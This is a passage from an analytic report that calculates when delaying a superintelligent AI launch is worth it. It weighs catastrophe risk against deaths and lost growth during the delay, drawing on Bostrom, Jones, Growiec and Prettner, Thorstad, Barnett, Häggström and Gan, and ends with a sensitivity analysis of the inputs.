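| Yearly risk that rises with income and then levels off | Highest eventual yearly risk | 8.9% | 1.7% | 0.009% | 0.00004% |

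One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028%, but the table and discussion both give 0.28%. The third row also includes a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction, which alone is too high for a planner with gamma 2 to accept. If the yearly risk kept rising with income instead of leveling off, a planner with gamma 1.5 or 2 would essentially never choose AI.

Growiec and Prettner treat gamma 1.5 as realistic and conclude that AI is worth developing only if it is almost completely safe. But the one-off formula with gamma 1.5 allows a risk of up to 25% for unlimited income, about 90 times their figure of 0.28%. The gap comes mainly from how much they assume a year of life is worth, and discounting and ordinary growth account for only a small part of it.

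They set welfare to zero at the lowest consumption that keeps a person alive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. If gamma is 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million for an American who consumes $40,000 a year. If gamma is 2, it is worth about 47,000 years of consumption. Few people make everyday decisions about safety as if their lives were worth this much.

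The tolerable risks of immediate extinction are quite different if a year of life is instead worth six years' consumption and the rest of the model stays the same.

| Value of a year of life | Gamma 1 | Gamma 1.5 | Gamma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in Growiec and Prettner | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| Six years' consumption | 59% | 16% | 7.8% |

Their broader finding holds, because a higher gamma still lowers the tolerable risk a great deal. But someone who uses their figures to reject a 1% risk is relying on a value of life far above what people's own choices imply.

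Like Bostrom's 97% limit, the 45% limit for gamma 1 applies only if the alternative is never launching. The same planner would give up 87.5% of consumption in every future year to remove a 10% chance of extinction.

### What this does to the price of a delay

Risk aversion also changes how much lost income matters when people wait. Take a person with forty years left and no discounting, and suppose a one-year delay postpones a rise in growth from 2% to 10%. The delay has to remove this much catastrophe risk to make up for the lost income:

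| Gamma | Break-even risk reduction for lost income |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 points |
| 2 | 0.29 points |
| 3 | 0.15 points |

Offsetting the deaths during the delay requires cutting catastrophe risk by 0.25 to 0.75 points, so with a gamma of 2 or 3 the deaths usually matter more than the lost income. The delay leaves people about 8% poorer in every later year, but after a decade or two of fast growth they are so rich that the loss barely affects their well-being. A person with a high gamma therefore has more reason to wait, both because the benefits of an early launch are smaller and because they don't justify as much risk.

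This result applies to people with incomes near the American average. The formula for gamma 2, like the logarithmic one, breaks down at low incomes, but its threshold is much higher, at about $5,700 a year. A calculation for poor countries needs a separate estimate of the value of a year of life there, and the income that people lose by waiting would count for more.

### Risk aversion over years of life

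Bostrom applies gamma to years of life instead of income. He values a life of x discounted, quality-adjusted years in proportion to x^(1 − gamma). Health economists who study how people value different lengths of life typically find exponents of 0.65 to 0.85, which correspond to gammas of 0.15 to 0.35. Bostrom's middle value for gamma is 0.26.

These numbers are much lower than the estimates for income, but the two scales aren't comparable. In the income formulas, the constants 7 and 6.5 separate zero welfare from zero income. For length of life, zero years means dying now, so a gamma of 1 or more would make immediate death infinitely bad. A person who believed that would refuse to take even a tiny added risk of immediate death.

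With a gamma of 0.26, doubling someone's remaining life makes it 1.67 times as valuable. They would therefore accept a risk of at most 40% for the doubling, rather than 50%, and would refuse the coin flip. If remaining life instead rises from 40 years to 1,400, without discounting, this risk aversion lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 93%. Even a gamma of 0.35 lowers it only to 90%.

The effect on the best launch date is also modest. In Bostrom's model without risk aversion, it is best to launch immediately when the initial risk is 20%, safety progress is 10% a year, the discount rate is 3% and life after the launch is twice as good. The best wait becomes about two months with a gamma of 0.15, 1.1 years with 0.26 and 1.9 years with 0.35. At today's death rate of 0.75%, instead of the model's 2.5%, a gamma of 0.26 lengthens the best wait from 2.4 years to 4.8.

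Part of this effect comes from counting years of life only from today. If a launch fails immediately, people get no further life, and the formula puts a very high value on the first few months after zero. A thirty-year-old might think of a failed launch as ending a life of thirty years. If the formula includes those years, an immediate launch is best again at the model's death rate, and the best wait at today's death rate falls from 4.8 years to 3.5. The studies of ordinary choices don't show which way of counting is right.

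Risk aversion over years of life can also make a delay harder to justify. The break-even figure of 0.25 points, for AI that only cures diseases, came from comparing a loss of 20 years with a loss of 60. With a gamma of 0.26, the first 20 years of remaining life are worth 44% as much as 60 years, rather than a third as much, so the figure rises to 0.33 points. This result also depends on counting only the years from today onward. If past years count as well, an old man's extra years come at the end of a long life and are worth less.

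### Applying ordinary choices to extraordinary ones

Estimates of gamma come from choices about ordinary incomes and lifespans, and small differences between formulas grow when they are applied to much longer lives. Bostrom also tries an exponential formula, which he matches to his main one at the discounted value of a successful launch. Health economists have fitted both formulas to data, and the main one usually fits better. For an undiscounted life of 1,400 years, the highest tolerable risk is 85% under the exponential formula and 93% under the main one. No study can test which formula is more accurate at that length, because nobody has lived that long.

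Some people think that extra years stop mattering much after about seventy. On that view, a risk from AI would be worth taking only if AI made life better or helped people reach seventy. Bostrom considers the view mistaken, because he suspects that people are thinking of the pain, frailty and loneliness that often come with old age now. A successful launch might remove these. He is probably right that these problems explain much of the view's appeal, but we can't infer from this how much a healthy person of 900 would value another century.

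The ceiling on the value of income raises a similar problem, because it depends on which goods exist. A king in the year 1000 could not have bought antibiotics at any price, so his best possible life was worse than one many people can afford today. If AI creates equally important new goods, the ceiling could rise, and a gamma estimated from today's goods would understate the benefits. New medicines are the clearest example, although a calculation may already count their benefits as longer life.

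Growiec and Prettner add that the gamma in their formula describes both how strongly people want to spread their spending evenly over time and how much extinction risk they accept. Someone who saves carefully for retirement need not be especially afraid of extinction. They also worry that the political leaders and heads of AI companies who make the decision may be unusually willing to take risks, in which case the average person's gamma would have little influence on what happens.

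The last difficulty is that everyone would die at once, which many people consider worse than the same expected number of separate deaths. Jones treats the two as equivalent but acknowledges that the other view could justify lower limits. Growiec and Prettner cite an evolutionary reason for that view. A group can recover from scattered deaths by having children, but not from everyone dying together, so evolution should have favored more caution about shared risks.

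A government could allow for risk aversion by applying gamma, the risk-aversion parameter, to the number of survivors. If it values outcomes by the square root of the number of people alive, gamma is 0.5. Losing 0.75% of the population during a one-year delay then lowers welfare by about 0.38%, while a catastrophe still reduces it to zero. The break-even risk reduction therefore falls from 0.75 percentage points to 0.38. With a gamma of 0.26, it would be 0.56. No experiment has measured the right gamma, and people's choices about their own safety can't be used to estimate it because those choices never put everyone else at risk.

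## Deciding whose lives count and over what period

Nearly all the calculations so far count only people who are already alive. If future people count too, a much smaller cut in risk can justify a delay. How much smaller depends mainly on how long humanity would last without a catastrophe. Figures without a source are this report's own calculations.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

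In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) starts by estimating how many future lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If an advanced civilization could support ten billion people around each star, 10^23 people could live there at once. If each person lives for a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster means that more than ten trillion people never live.

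This looks like a reason to hurry for a utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible. Bostrom concludes the opposite, because a delay loses a small part of the future while a catastrophe loses all of it. Suppose the stars can support life for *T* more years, whatever people do. A launch now gives an expected (1 − P0)*T* years of this civilization, and a launch after *D* years gives (1 − P1)(*T* − *D*). The delay breaks even when

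P0 − P1 = (1 − P1) × *D*/*T*

This is the simplest break-even formula, except that the share of the future lost to the delay replaces the share of people who die waiting. The number of people around each star cancels out because it multiplies both losses.

If *T* is a billion years and little risk remains after the delay, waiting 10 million years uses up 1% of the future and breaks even if it removes one percentage point of risk. Bostrom puts the break-even delay for one percentage point at "over 10 million years" because galaxies last for billions of years. A one-year delay has to remove only a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

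Bostrom's argument is about reducing total existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of anything else that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. That total includes whatever might go wrong during a delay, so it doesn't follow that people should wait millions of years for a slightly safer AI. Ord puts the risk from continuing dangers such as asteroids and nuclear war at 0.003% a year. If superintelligence would have prevented these dangers, they would cancel a one-percentage-point reduction in AI risk in about 330 years. With new technologies included, at 0.08% a year, that would take about 12 years.

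### Existing people with very long lives

A longer future lowers the break-even figure only if future people count. The table assumes that AI defeats aging and that little risk remains after the delay. In the middle column, people now alive would live for the stated time after a successful launch. In the last column, humanity would last that long, and other people would eventually replace those who died waiting.

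| Years after a successful launch | Break-even for a one-year delay, existing people only | Break-even for a one-year delay, future people included |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 points | 0.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.75 points | 0.01 points |
| 1 million | 0.75 points | 0.0001 points |
| 1 billion | 0.75 points | 0.0000001 points |

For existing people, a longer life raises the loss from delay and the loss from catastrophe by the same proportion. For humanity as a whole, a longer future raises only the loss from catastrophe, because a year's delay still uses up one year. The figures in the last column are upper limits, since people would also get some value from the year they spent waiting. The two views give about the same answer if humanity has roughly 130 years left.

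Bostrom concluded in 2003 that a utilitarian who counts everyone should always choose safety over speed, while one who counts only existing people has to weigh those people's risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe. Future people drop out of the second calculation because a policy as large as delaying AI changes when couples conceive, and therefore which children are born. Different people will exist if AI is delayed, so the delay doesn't make the same future people better or worse off.

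He also considered someone who doubts that anyone now alive will ever benefit from such technology. Given how poor technological forecasts have been, he thought it unreasonable to put the chance below about 1%. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a launch gives people 1,400 more years, and otherwise it does nothing for them. Each person who dies during the delay then loses 14 expected years, while each person who dies in a catastrophe loses those 14 plus the ordinary 40, so the break-even figure is 0.19 points. If the possible gain is instead a billion years, a 1% chance of it is worth 10 million years, so the ordinary 40 hardly matter and the figure returns to 0.75.

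### If the danger never ends

Humanity will have a billion-year future only if it survives everything else, which the philosopher David Thorstad doubts. His *High risk, low reward* (2023) begins with a simple model, which he credits to Ord, in which every century has the same value and the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected number of further centuries is then (1 − *r*)/*r*, which is four at a risk of 20% a century and 999 at 0.1%.

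The model changes the break-even point for a delay. If the continuing risk is the same before and after AI is launched, a one-year delay breaks even when it reduces AI risk by as much as one year of continuing risk. A civilization that launches a year later can expect just as long a future after launch, so the only loss is the chance that humanity ends during the extra year.

| Continuing risk per century | Expected length of the future | Break-even for a one-year delay |
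|---|---|---|
| 20% | 450 years | 0.22 points |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 0.01 points |
| 0.1% | 100,000 years | 0.001 points |
| One in a million | 100 million years | 0.000001 points |

The first row gives 450 years rather than 400 because Thorstad counts only completed centuries. At 20%, the break-even figure is about two million times Bostrom's, so the objection greatly affects the claim about ten million years, but it affects the choice about AI much less. Even 0.22 points is under a third of the 0.75 that existing people would require, and the two would be equal only if the continuing risk exceeded 50% a century.

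In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) tests a later example of Bostrom's, in which a billion people live on Earth for a billion years. Humanity would have only one chance in 100 million of lasting that long even if it kept existential risk to between one and two in a million per century. An even chance would require a risk of about seven in 100 million per century. Many of the people who think existential risk deserves priority put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

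Thorstad also finds that halving this century's risk is worth the same whether it starts at 20% or at 2%. Halving the higher risk removes ten times as many percentage points, but the future it protects is only a tenth as long. The earlier finding that a delay is easier to justify when P is high still holds, because people face the risk of a single launch only once. A 20% risk at launch doesn't shorten the future of those who survive it, whereas a 20% risk in every century does. Thorstad's result applies to someone who expects high risk to continue indefinitely, whether from many sources or from an endless series of dangerous launches.

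People who worry about existential risk often reply that the present is unusually dangerous, and that risk will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. *High risk, low reward* calls this the time of perils hypothesis and argues that the evidence for it is weak. If it is true, humanity can again expect a long future. But if superintelligence would end the dangerous period, waiting prolongs that period. The break-even figure then stays near the yearly background risk, about 0.08 percentage points on Ord's estimates, however long the future might be. *A simple model of agi deployment risk* uses this reasoning to conclude that a risk of a few percent can be a rational gamble for humanity, even without counting the people who die waiting.

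A second reply is that nobody knows the continuing risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years, and adds that the yearly risk could be far below 0.1%. Averaging over the possibilities favors the optimistic ones, because they contain most of the expected future. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%, the expected future is 5,500 years and the break-even figure is 0.018 points, much closer to 0.01 than to 0.1. A 1% chance of a billion years lowers it to 0.00001 points. Thorstad's objection therefore works only if we are nearly certain that serious risk will continue, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure.

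Discounting, like continuing risk, raises the break-even figure. One forum writer who favors faster AI would seriously consider supporting a five-year delay that lowered existential risk by ten percentage points, but would refuse one that lowered it by only 0.001 points, although this is 2,000 times the break-even figure for a billion-year future. The writer thinks that even people who care about future lives as much as present ones should discount a little, because forecasts become less reliable further into the future. A rate of 0.1% a year would raise the break-even figure for a one-year delay to as much as 0.1 points. But unreliable forecasts are mainly a reason to doubt that a delay would lower the risk by an amount as tiny and exact as 0.001 points, and they don't make future lives less valuable.

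### The thresholds that people choose

In the 2025 forum exchange about a five-year slowdown, the writer who expected it to halve the risk put their own break-even point, all things considered, at a reduction in existential risk of about 0.1 percentage points per year of delay. Most of this came from the danger of a shock during the delay, such as a nuclear war. If deaths during the wait were the only loss, the writer would accept a year of delay for a reduction of 0.002 points.

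About 0.7% of people die each year, so the second figure implies that an existential catastrophe is some 350 times as bad as the death of everyone now alive. That gives the future a lot of weight, but far less than a billion-year future would have if every life counted equally. The writer deliberately left some room for common-sense moral intuitions.

The participants disagreed about which figure fits common sense. The same writer guessed 0.1 points, because most people care more about their children growing up, and about humanity having some future, than about defeating aging. The skeptic about delay guessed nearer to 1 point. He pointed out that people spend vastly more on health care than on preventing extinction, that governments run up debts for later generations to pay, and that birth rates are falling almost everywhere. The first writer answered that people spend little on fighting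 aging either, and that the figure implied by their behavior might be somewhat below the 0.25% yearly death rate of Americans in their thirties. The skeptic replied that much ordinary medicine, and every campaign against smoking, is in effect spending on aging, and the first writer partly conceded this.

A third commenter doubted that any government would knowingly accept a 0.1% risk of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner, and suggested 0.01% instead. The first writer noted that governments already tolerate large risks from nuclear weapons. The wording of the trade may also affect how people judge it, since adding 0.1 percentage points of risk to gain a year sounds worse than giving up a year to remove the same risk.

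| Basis for the threshold | Break-even for a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| The skeptic's reading of common sense | About 1 point |
| Existing people only, if AI defeats aging | 0.75 points |
| The first writer, all things considered | 0.1 points |
| The third commenter's guess about governments | 0.01 points |
| The first writer, if deaths are the only loss | 0.002 points |
| A billion-year future | 0.0000001 points |

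The choice among these moral views changes the answer only when safety research is slow or the initial risk is low. If the initial risk is 20%, a five-year delay that halves it removes an average of two percentage points a year, which is enough to justify the delay on every row of the table. A five-year delay that eliminates only a twentieth of the risk removes 0.2 points a year, which is enough for the first writer but not for someone who counts only existing people.

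### A pause until 2100

A supporter of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development, has done the calculation for a much longer delay. The supporter assumes that superintelligence has a 50% chance of going well if it arrives by 2034 and a 70% chance if it arrives in 2100. A good outcome in 2034 is valued at the yearly output of a trillion Earths, and the supporter reduces this by 1% for a 66-year wait to account for the people who suffer and die in the meantime. The assumed loss if AI goes wrong, a trillion future lives at a million dollars each, is negligible by comparison.

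Launching in 2034 is then worth 50% of the best outcome, and launching in 2100 is worth 69.3% (70% of 99%). The pause would break even if it raised the chance of success by half a percentage point, so the assumed gain of 20 points is about 40 times the break-even amount.

This conclusion survives large changes to the numbers, though the writer goes too far in believing that no reasonable numbers would reverse it. Other catastrophes would cancel the benefit of the pause if they had about a 0.5% chance of ending humanity in each year of it, which is six times the rate implied by Ord's estimates. A commenter objected that a universe run by misaligned AIs might still have some value. On the writer's numbers, launching in 2034 would be the better choice only if such a universe were worth more than about 95% as much as a good human future.

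Counting only existing people does reverse the conclusion. If the death rate starts at 0.75% and rises by 3.8% a year, about 11% of the people alive at the start of a 66-year pause would live to see its end in 2100. A person alive at the start would have about an 8% chance of surviving both the pause and the launch, compared with 50% if AI were launched in 2034. Even if the 2100 launch were perfectly safe, that chance would rise only to about 11%.

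### AIs as successors

In the forum essay that led to his exchange about a ten-year pause, Barnett argues that many people who cite future generations as a reason to delay AI are not reasoning as utilitarians. The usual case for delay is that losing the long-term future would be overwhelmingly bad and that slowing AI makes this loss less likely. An asteroid that wiped out all complex life would cause that loss, but AIs that killed or displaced humanity could go on to build their own civilization across the galaxy. If those AIs were conscious, or had preferences that mattered, an impartial utilitarian would have to count their well-being too.

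On this view, the people alive at the time would suffer a terrible loss, but the future might be little or no worse. Barnett compares the change to the ordinary replacement of one human generation by the next. He concludes that anyone who still considers human extinction uniquely bad is giving the species a special importance that utilitarianism doesn't. Without that preference, the calculation again depends on existing people, and for their sake he favors faster AI development if the risk is low, such as below 15%.

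Barnett's argument depends on how closely the two futures match in value. If an AI civilization were worth 90% as much as a human one, a takeover would lose a tenth of the future's value, and the break-even figure for a billion-year future would rise tenfold, to only 0.000001 points. For it to reach the 0.75 points required when only existing people count, the two futures would have to be equal in expected value to within about one part in eight million. Barnett replies that AI civilization could be better or worse, that nobody has good evidence which, and that we should suspend judgment. But in an expected-value calculation, even a slight reason to favor one side would outweigh everything that happens to existing people.

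Commenters offered several such reasons. One commenter argued that future humans will share most of our values because they inherit our genes and culture, whereas AIs may care about very different things. Barnett replied that developers will train AIs on human data, and that "our values" already vary widely between people. The same commenter added that each generation has obligations to the next, so people today have no right to hand the next generation's influence over to AIs. Another commenter doubted that AIs will have experiences or preferences of the kind that matter, since even a thermostat can seem to have a goal. Barnett expects economic pressure to produce AIs with complex preferences, and points out that most arguments for AI risk already depend on the assumption that AIs will pursue their own goals.

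Barnett allows that someone could make a utilitarian case for delay by arguing that AIs won't be conscious, or that misaligned ones would cause enormous suffering, but he complains that people rarely do. This is a fair criticism of how some people argue, but it doesn't address other reasons for delay. One commenter, for example, simply wants humanity to continue. Barnett cares more about his family and friends than an impartial utilitarian would, so he can hardly object to partiality as such.

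He doubts, though, that most people put the species first. He compares two scenarios. In the first, everyone enjoys a hundred years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens take over the world. In the second, everyone has two hellish years before a painful death, and new humans replace them. He expects most people to prefer the first. They probably would, but the scenarios differ in how well people live and die as well as in whether humanity survives. The preference would show that people would not sacrifice everything for humanity's continuation, but not how much they would sacrifice.

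### Priority for the old, the sick and the poor

Even if only existing people count, some views don't count them equally. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this favors an earlier launch, because old and sick people are the least able to wait, and people with miserable lives have less to lose and more to gain.

Suppose 100 of the village's 1,000 people are old, and that five of them die each year, along with 2.5 of the other 900. AI would restore everyone to youthful health. The table shows the effect of giving the old more or less weight.

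| Weight on an old villager's interests | Break-even for a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| Double | 1.1 points |
| Equal | 0.75 points |
| Half | 0.53 points |
| None | 0.28 points |

Doubling the weight doesn't double the figure, because the old would die in a catastrophe too.

Old people have fewer years ahead of them than the young but have already lived more, so it isn't obvious that they are worse off. Bostrom rejects the idea that years already lived should weaken someone's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have the stronger claim. Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare whole lifespans. In rich countries, people now around 80 may have the shortest expected lifespans, because the young can expect decades of further medical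 progress and the very oldest have already outlived most people. Comparing lifespans therefore also favors an earlier launch in rich countries, but high infant mortality makes the result less clear in poor ones.

The poor have a similar claim. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in remaining years is smaller because poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom finds that it remains. His argument assumes that AI's benefits would reach poor people reasonably soon. If the benefits arrived decades late, poor people would bear the full risk of a launch, and many of those alive today would die before benefiting.

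The last row of the table is close to the view that life past seventy adds little, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view. On this view, a delay does little harm to the old, while a failed launch would take from the young the decades that matter most. The true figure would be lower than 0.28 points, because many of the younger people who die are already approaching seventy. Bostrom rejects the view but accepts that it would make the best launch date significantly later. He distinguishes it from the view that everyone deserves a normal lifespan as a matter of fairness. On that second view, a fair share would presumably rise to 500 years if people normally lived that long.

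### Wishes for children and for humanity

Existing people also care about others. A grandmother might want AI launched soon for her own sake but later for the sake of her grandchildren, who can wait longer. Her grandchildren might want it sooner for her sake. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

A wish for humanity to continue has no such counterpart. Suppose each person values humanity's continuation *k* times as much as their own remaining life. A catastrophe then takes 1 + *k* lives' worth of value from each person, while a death during the delay still takes one. The break-even figure for a year of delay becomes

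0.75/(1 + *k*)

If people care about humanity's future as much as their own, the break-even reduction in catastrophe risk is 0.38 percentage points. For it to fall to 0.1 points, they would have to care 6.5 times as much about humanity's future as about their own, or 1.8 times as much if they also gave no weight to the deaths of old people. This method includes future people in the calculation without assuming that they matter in their own right or requiring anyone to think about billions of years.

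Estimates of *k* are hardly more than guesses. One commenter on Bostrom's paper said that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all went on to lead happy lives. This example is useful because it separates the end of humanity from anyone's early death. The commenter also cited climate policies that look decades ahead and plans to contain nuclear waste for centuries. Another commenter answered with a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which people who were asked about human extinction in the most straightforward way didn't find it uniquely bad. Both commenters can be right, since people may care about humanity's future without caring about it more than they care about their own lives.

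Bostrom leaves this wish out of his model. He told critics that it belongs in an analysis of how to minimize existential risk, which he had originally planned to include. In the opening note of the LessWrong version, he says that this analysis "might never get done".

### Preferences and consent

The omission angered the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had long admired Bostrom's work on existential risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses Bostrom of publishing a case for speed while leaving himself room to deny that he recommends it. Häggström argues that researchers are responsible for which question they answer first, especially if there may be no time to answer the second.

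Häggström also objects that Bostrom calculates what would be good for people instead of finding out what they want. He expects that ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He considers it paternalistic to reply that they misunderstand their own interests, and he won't accept paternalism that risks killing everyone. He would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, but not from every person, since that would amount to a ban. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent.

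Bostrom has answered similar complaints from readers on LessWrong. He suggests treating the person-affecting view as one party in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical views share influence over a decision, rather than as correct on its own. He thinks it useful to work out what each view implies, and his earlier papers did so for the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments behave. He also rejected the charge that his comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's wishes, replying that the patient makes the final decision and an analysis of the risks can inform it. He expects the decision about AI to come from processes that are neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so he is more interested in how people might improve the outcome at the margin. He conceded that others will probably quote the paper without its qualifications.

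These replies answer the charge that the calculation is illegitimate, but not the demand for consent. A break-even figure can't represent that demand because it measures only whether people gain on average, not who may impose the risk on them. A launch could be a good bet for the average person and still be wrong if most people had refused it.

Waiting also affects people without their consent. A woman with a fatal disease might accept a 10% risk for a chance of a cure, and a delay would take that choice away from her. In another discussion of Bostrom's paper, two commenters disagreed about whether this wrongs her. One argued that the disease kills her, and that failing to save someone is less serious than killing them. The other replied that a government that forcibly stops companies from developing a cure is more like someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. Anyone who accepts the first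 argument will hold launching to a higher standard than waiting and want majority agreement only for the launch, while anyone who accepts the second must also consider whether a majority supports the delay.

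## Checking which assumptions decide the answer

People who disagree about delaying AI may disagree about how dangerous it is, how fast researchers are making it safer, or how much future people matter. Putting every input into one calculation shows which of these disagreements would change the decision. Figures without a source are this report's own calculations.

### A complete sum for two years

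Suppose a government can launch now or in two years. The table gives a low, middle and high value for each of seven inputs.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial catastrophe risk | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| Safety progress per year | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| Background risk per year | 0.003% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| Break-even reduction for deaths, per year of delay | 0.25 points | 0.54 points | 0.75 points |
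| Extra growth from AI per year | 1 point | 3 points | 8 points |
| Risk aversion over income (gamma) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Badness of a catastrophe, as a multiple of the loss to existing people | 1 | 2 | 350 |

The middle risk of 10% is the median answer from Kauk's language models, and lies between the AI researchers' median of 5% and their mean of 16.2%. The three values for deaths correspond to AI that only cures diseases, AI that slows aging, and AI that defeats it. In the last row, 1 means only existing people count, and 2 means people care about humanity's future as much as about their own lives. The forum writer would accept a year of delay to reduce catastrophe risk by 0.002 percentage points, which implies a value of about 350.

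With the middle values, two years of research lower the risk from 10% to 8.1%, so the delay removes 1.9 points. Offsetting the deaths during the delay takes a reduction of 1.08 points, and offsetting the lost income takes another 0.40, for a total of 1.48. This halves to 0.74 because a catastrophe is twice as bad as the loss to existing people. Background risk adds 0.16 points, which are not halved because a background catastrophe would end humanity too. The total of 0.90 counts only if the later launch succeeds, which has a probability of 91.9%, so the delay has to remove 0.83 points. It removes more than twice that, so the government should wait.

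The calculation doesn't count deaths from poverty separately because the income figure already covers them. It is slightly biased toward launching because it ignores the two years that people would live before a failed launch, and because it spreads the lost income over forty years although people in the middle case would live much longer. It uses the observed death rate of 0.75% a year. With Bostrom's constant rate of 2.5%, the delay would have to reduce catastrophe risk by 2.0 percentage points, and the answer would reverse.

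### Changing one input at a time

In the middle case, waiting removes 2.3 times as much risk as it must to break even. The government should wait if this ratio is above 1 and launch if it is below. The next table shows the ratio when each input is set to its low and high values while the others stay at their middle values, with the most influential inputs first.

| Input | Ratio at low value | Ratio at high value | Verdict flips at |
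|---|---|---|---|
| Initial risk | 0.43 (launch) | 18 | 4.6% |
| Safety progress | 0.25 (launch) | 6.0 | 4.2% a year |
| Badness of a catastrophe | 1.3 | 13 | No flip |
| Background risk | 2.8 | 0.88 (launch) | 0.66% a year |
| Deaths during the delay | 3.4 | 1.9 | No flip |
| Risk aversion | 1.8 | 2.5 | No flip |
| Extra growth | 2.6 | 2.1 | No flip |

The ranking depends partly on the range chosen for each input, since a wider range makes any input look more influential. But the gaps are large, with initial risk changing the ratio about fortyfold and growth changing it by only a quarter.

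Growth and risk aversion come last in the table, although economists' models of AI risk usually emphasize them. In *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), a summary and extension of Jones's model, Houlden writes that the risk people should tolerate depends mainly on the growth AI would bring, the danger it poses and how quickly extra income loses value. Growth and risk aversion matter less here because a two-year delay only postpones the growth, while Jones's planner may give it up forever.

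All three inputs that reverse the conclusion are matters of fact. How bad the end of humanity would be is a question of value, and risk aversion is largely one too. Economists can estimate gamma, the measure of risk aversion, from people's choices, but a government still has to decide whether those choices should guide how it handles a risk to everyone. The figure for deaths also contains a value judgment, because it counts years of life rather than deaths.

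So in the middle case, people with very different values should agree to wait. Shulman and Thornley make a similar argument about government policy in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They don't think democratic governments can use an appeal to future generations as a guide, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

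The agreement is fragile, though. For someone who counts only existing people, the delay must remove 1.5 points of risk to be worthwhile, and it removes only 1.9. If that person also has a gamma of 1 and expects AI to raise growth to 10%, the delay must remove 3.0 points, so it is no longer worthwhile. Values also matter more when the facts favor waiting less strongly. If safety progress is only 3% a year, the delay removes 0.6 points, which is enough at the highest weight on humanity's future but not at the other two.

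### Initial risk and safety progress together

A delay reduces risk by roughly the initial risk multiplied by the yearly rate of progress and the number of years. In the middle case, halving either the initial risk or the yearly rate of progress to 5% doesn't change the verdict. Halving both reverses it, because the delay then removes only 0.49 percentage points of risk and needs to remove 0.86 to break even.

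The table shows how many percentage points a two-year delay removes, and the verdict when the other five inputs have their middle values.

| Safety progress per year | Initial risk 2% | Initial risk 10% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04, launch | 0.20, launch | 0.40, launch | 1.0, wait |
| 5% | 0.20, launch | 0.98, wait | 2.0, wait | 4.9, wait |
| 10% | 0.38, launch | 1.9, wait | 3.8, wait | 9.5, wait |
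| 30% | 1.0, wait | 5.1, wait | 10, wait | 26, wait |

Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% should wait if they think research is going very well, while someone who puts it at 20% should launch if they think research is achieving almost nothing.

The rate of progress may lie far outside the table. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. Gan models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and making its models more capable, and takes the numbers from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With those numbers, the danger from a given AI model would halve every 2.9 months if all the computing power went to safety research. That is progress of about 94% a year, three times the high value above.

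In this scenario, developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control, which is a broader category of catastrophe than extinction. The company can instead do safety research first and then follow its original development schedule, reaching each milestone at most a year late. Because computing power keeps growing, the delayed schedule uses a smaller share of it and leaves more for safety. The risk falls to 8%, even if research productivity is only about 0.7 times the fitted value. If productivity is below 0.57 times that value, no plan can keep the monthly danger below Gan's limit without a longer delay.

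A pause also stops only part of the danger. Gan distinguishes the danger of advancing to a stronger model from the danger of keeping an existing one in use, which continues every month. If existing models had a 0.1% chance per month of causing a catastrophe, two years of waiting would add about 2.4 percentage points of risk, more than the 1.9 removed in the middle case. Safety research might reduce this danger too, as it does in Gan's model. But a calculation that assumes nothing can go wrong during a pause would leave this danger out.

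### Average the outcomes

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari notes the "huge uncertainty" in the inputs to Jones's paper, but argues against abandoning an important problem for lack of data. The usual shortcut is to use an average for each input. If only the initial risk is uncertain and the length of the delay is fixed, this works because the benefit and harm of waiting are proportional to that risk, but it fails when inputs are related.

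Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the initial risk of catastrophe is 2% and falls by 30% a year. If it is hard, the risk is 38% and falls by 1% a year. Calculating from the averages, 20% and 15.5%, suggests that a two-year delay lowers the risk by 5.7 percentage points. But the delay lowers it by only 1.0 point in the easy case and 0.8 in the hard one, an average of 0.9. Someone who counts only existing people needs a reduction of about 1.3 points to justify the delay, so using the averages would lead them to favor it wrongly. High risk and slow progress seem likely to occur together, because whatever makes alignment dangerous probably also makes it slow to solve.

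Using an average rate of progress also exaggerates how much a long delay reduces the risk. If the risk is equally likely to stay constant or to fall by 20% every year, an average of 55% of it remains after ten years. Using the average rate of 10% a year gives only 35%.

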